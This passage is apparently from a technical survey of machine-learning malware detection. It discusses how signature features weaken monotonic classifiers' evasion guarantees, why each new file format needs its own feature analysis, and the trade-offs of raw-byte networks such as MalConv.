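Experts can also misjudge what attackers can do. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not get a trusted company's signature on their malware. Microsoft has since described LockerGoga and several other malware families with valid signatures. The effect of such a mistake on a monotonic detector depends on how its features record the signature.

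Incer and colleagues use a feature for each trusted signer that is 1 when the signer's signature is missing. Suppose a malicious program scores 0.92 without the signature, and the threshold is 0.871. If the attacker obtains the signature, the feature falls from 1 to 0 and the score may fall below the threshold, for example to 0.60. The classifier is still monotonic, but its guarantee against evasion fails because it also assumes that attackers cannot lower any feature.

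The guarantee still holds for malware that the detector flags even with the signature. If another program scores 0.95 without the signature and 0.90 with it, the detector flags it either way, and adding content cannot change this. A defender can therefore estimate the damage in advance by setting all the signature features of known malware to 0 and counting how many files the detector still flags.

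Other ways of recording a signature lead to different weaknesses:

| Feature | Attacker obtains a signature | Attacker removes a signature | Can a signature help clear a benign program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the signature is missing | Score may fall | Score cannot fall | Yes |
| 1 if the signature is present | Score cannot fall | Score may fall | No |
| No signature feature | No effect | No effect | No |

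With the second type of feature, a stolen certificate is useless to the attacker, but removing a signature can help malware evade detection if the classifier has learned to treat that signer as suspicious. If signatures are left out, as in Microsoft's monotonic models, neither a stolen certificate nor a removed signature helps the attacker. However, a reputable signature can then no longer prevent a false alarm.

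LockerGoga's signature would probably not have helped it evade Incer and colleagues' detector, because they trusted only well-known signers. But signing malware with a certificate stolen from one of those companies could lower its score.

Retraining would eventually correct the mistake, because Incer and colleagues trust only signers with no known malware. But the company's genuine programs would then also lose the benefit of its signature. A similar mistake about Symantec's reputation score could do more harm, because the classifier used that feature most often.

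### A new file format needs a new analysis

An analysis of what attackers can change applies to only one file format. Attackers can hide the name of a function that a Windows program uses, which removes the name from the import table. An Android app normally can't use a protected function without declaring the permission. Attackers can often delete content from a PDF when they would have to keep the equivalent content in a Windows program. The proof for monotonic classifiers works for any format, but someone has to work out which features have values that attackers cannot lower in each new format.

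Existing rule collections can also cover some kinds of software poorly. Zhang and colleagues examined 4,574 YARA rules and 2,841 rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code. Only 46 of the YARA rules and 334 of the Semgrep rules concerned open-source software packages, so experts would have had to start almost from scratch for these packages.

EMBER2024 covers six file formats, but the features that carry over most easily between them, such as byte histograms, are also among the easiest to manipulate. Features that describe a program's imports or sections have to be specific to each format.

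Automatic methods of choosing features reduce this work but do not eliminate it, because someone who knows the new format still has to provide the parser or example attacks these methods need.

### Learning from raw bytes instead

The main argument for training a network on a file's raw bytes is that expert knowledge is hard to produce and maintain. When Raff and colleagues introduced MalConv in 2017, they pointed out that few people have the expertise to design features. A network trained on raw bytes also has no feature-extraction code to maintain, so other researchers can reproduce and extend it more easily.

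Results on ordinary files support this argument. *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017) reports that a network given the header's raw bytes outperformed a model given expert-defined features from the same header. MalConv kept improving as its training set grew to two million files, while a simpler model based on short byte sequences appeared to stop improving. Eljamal and Hendawi (2026), in *Bytes to Threats*, report 98.35% accuracy for a newer raw-byte network called MalwareFormer, but its false positive rate of 1.94% is almost 20 times the 0.1% that many uses require.

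MalConv still relied on some expertise. Raff and colleagues used their knowledge of the file format to design a network that can recognise a pattern anywhere in a file.

Finding a design that worked also took a lot of trial and error. The network had to learn from files of up to two million bytes, each with only one label. Deeper networks, with up to 13 layers, did worse. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that usually speeds up training, stopped the network from learning. Training on separate chunks of a file gave accuracies of up to 95%, but accuracy often fell to 65–80% on new data.

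Raw-byte networks also tend to need more data. Ponte and colleagues note that simpler models can work well with smaller datasets when experts have designed the features, whereas deep networks need large datasets to learn features. The training files also need labels, which usually come from antivirus products and therefore from earlier expert work. MalConv's two million training files came from an antivirus company.

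Learning from raw bytes does not end the contest with attackers. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) acknowledges that this approach saves labour and that hand-made features had led to an arms race, but it then studies ways of evading MalConv, a detector that learns from raw bytes. *EXE-Bench* warns that good results on ordinary test files do not show how robust a detector is or how stable it will be over time.

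Defending a raw-byte network also requires knowledge of the file format. The defender has to locate a file's sections for chunk voting and find edits that leave the program working for adversarial training.
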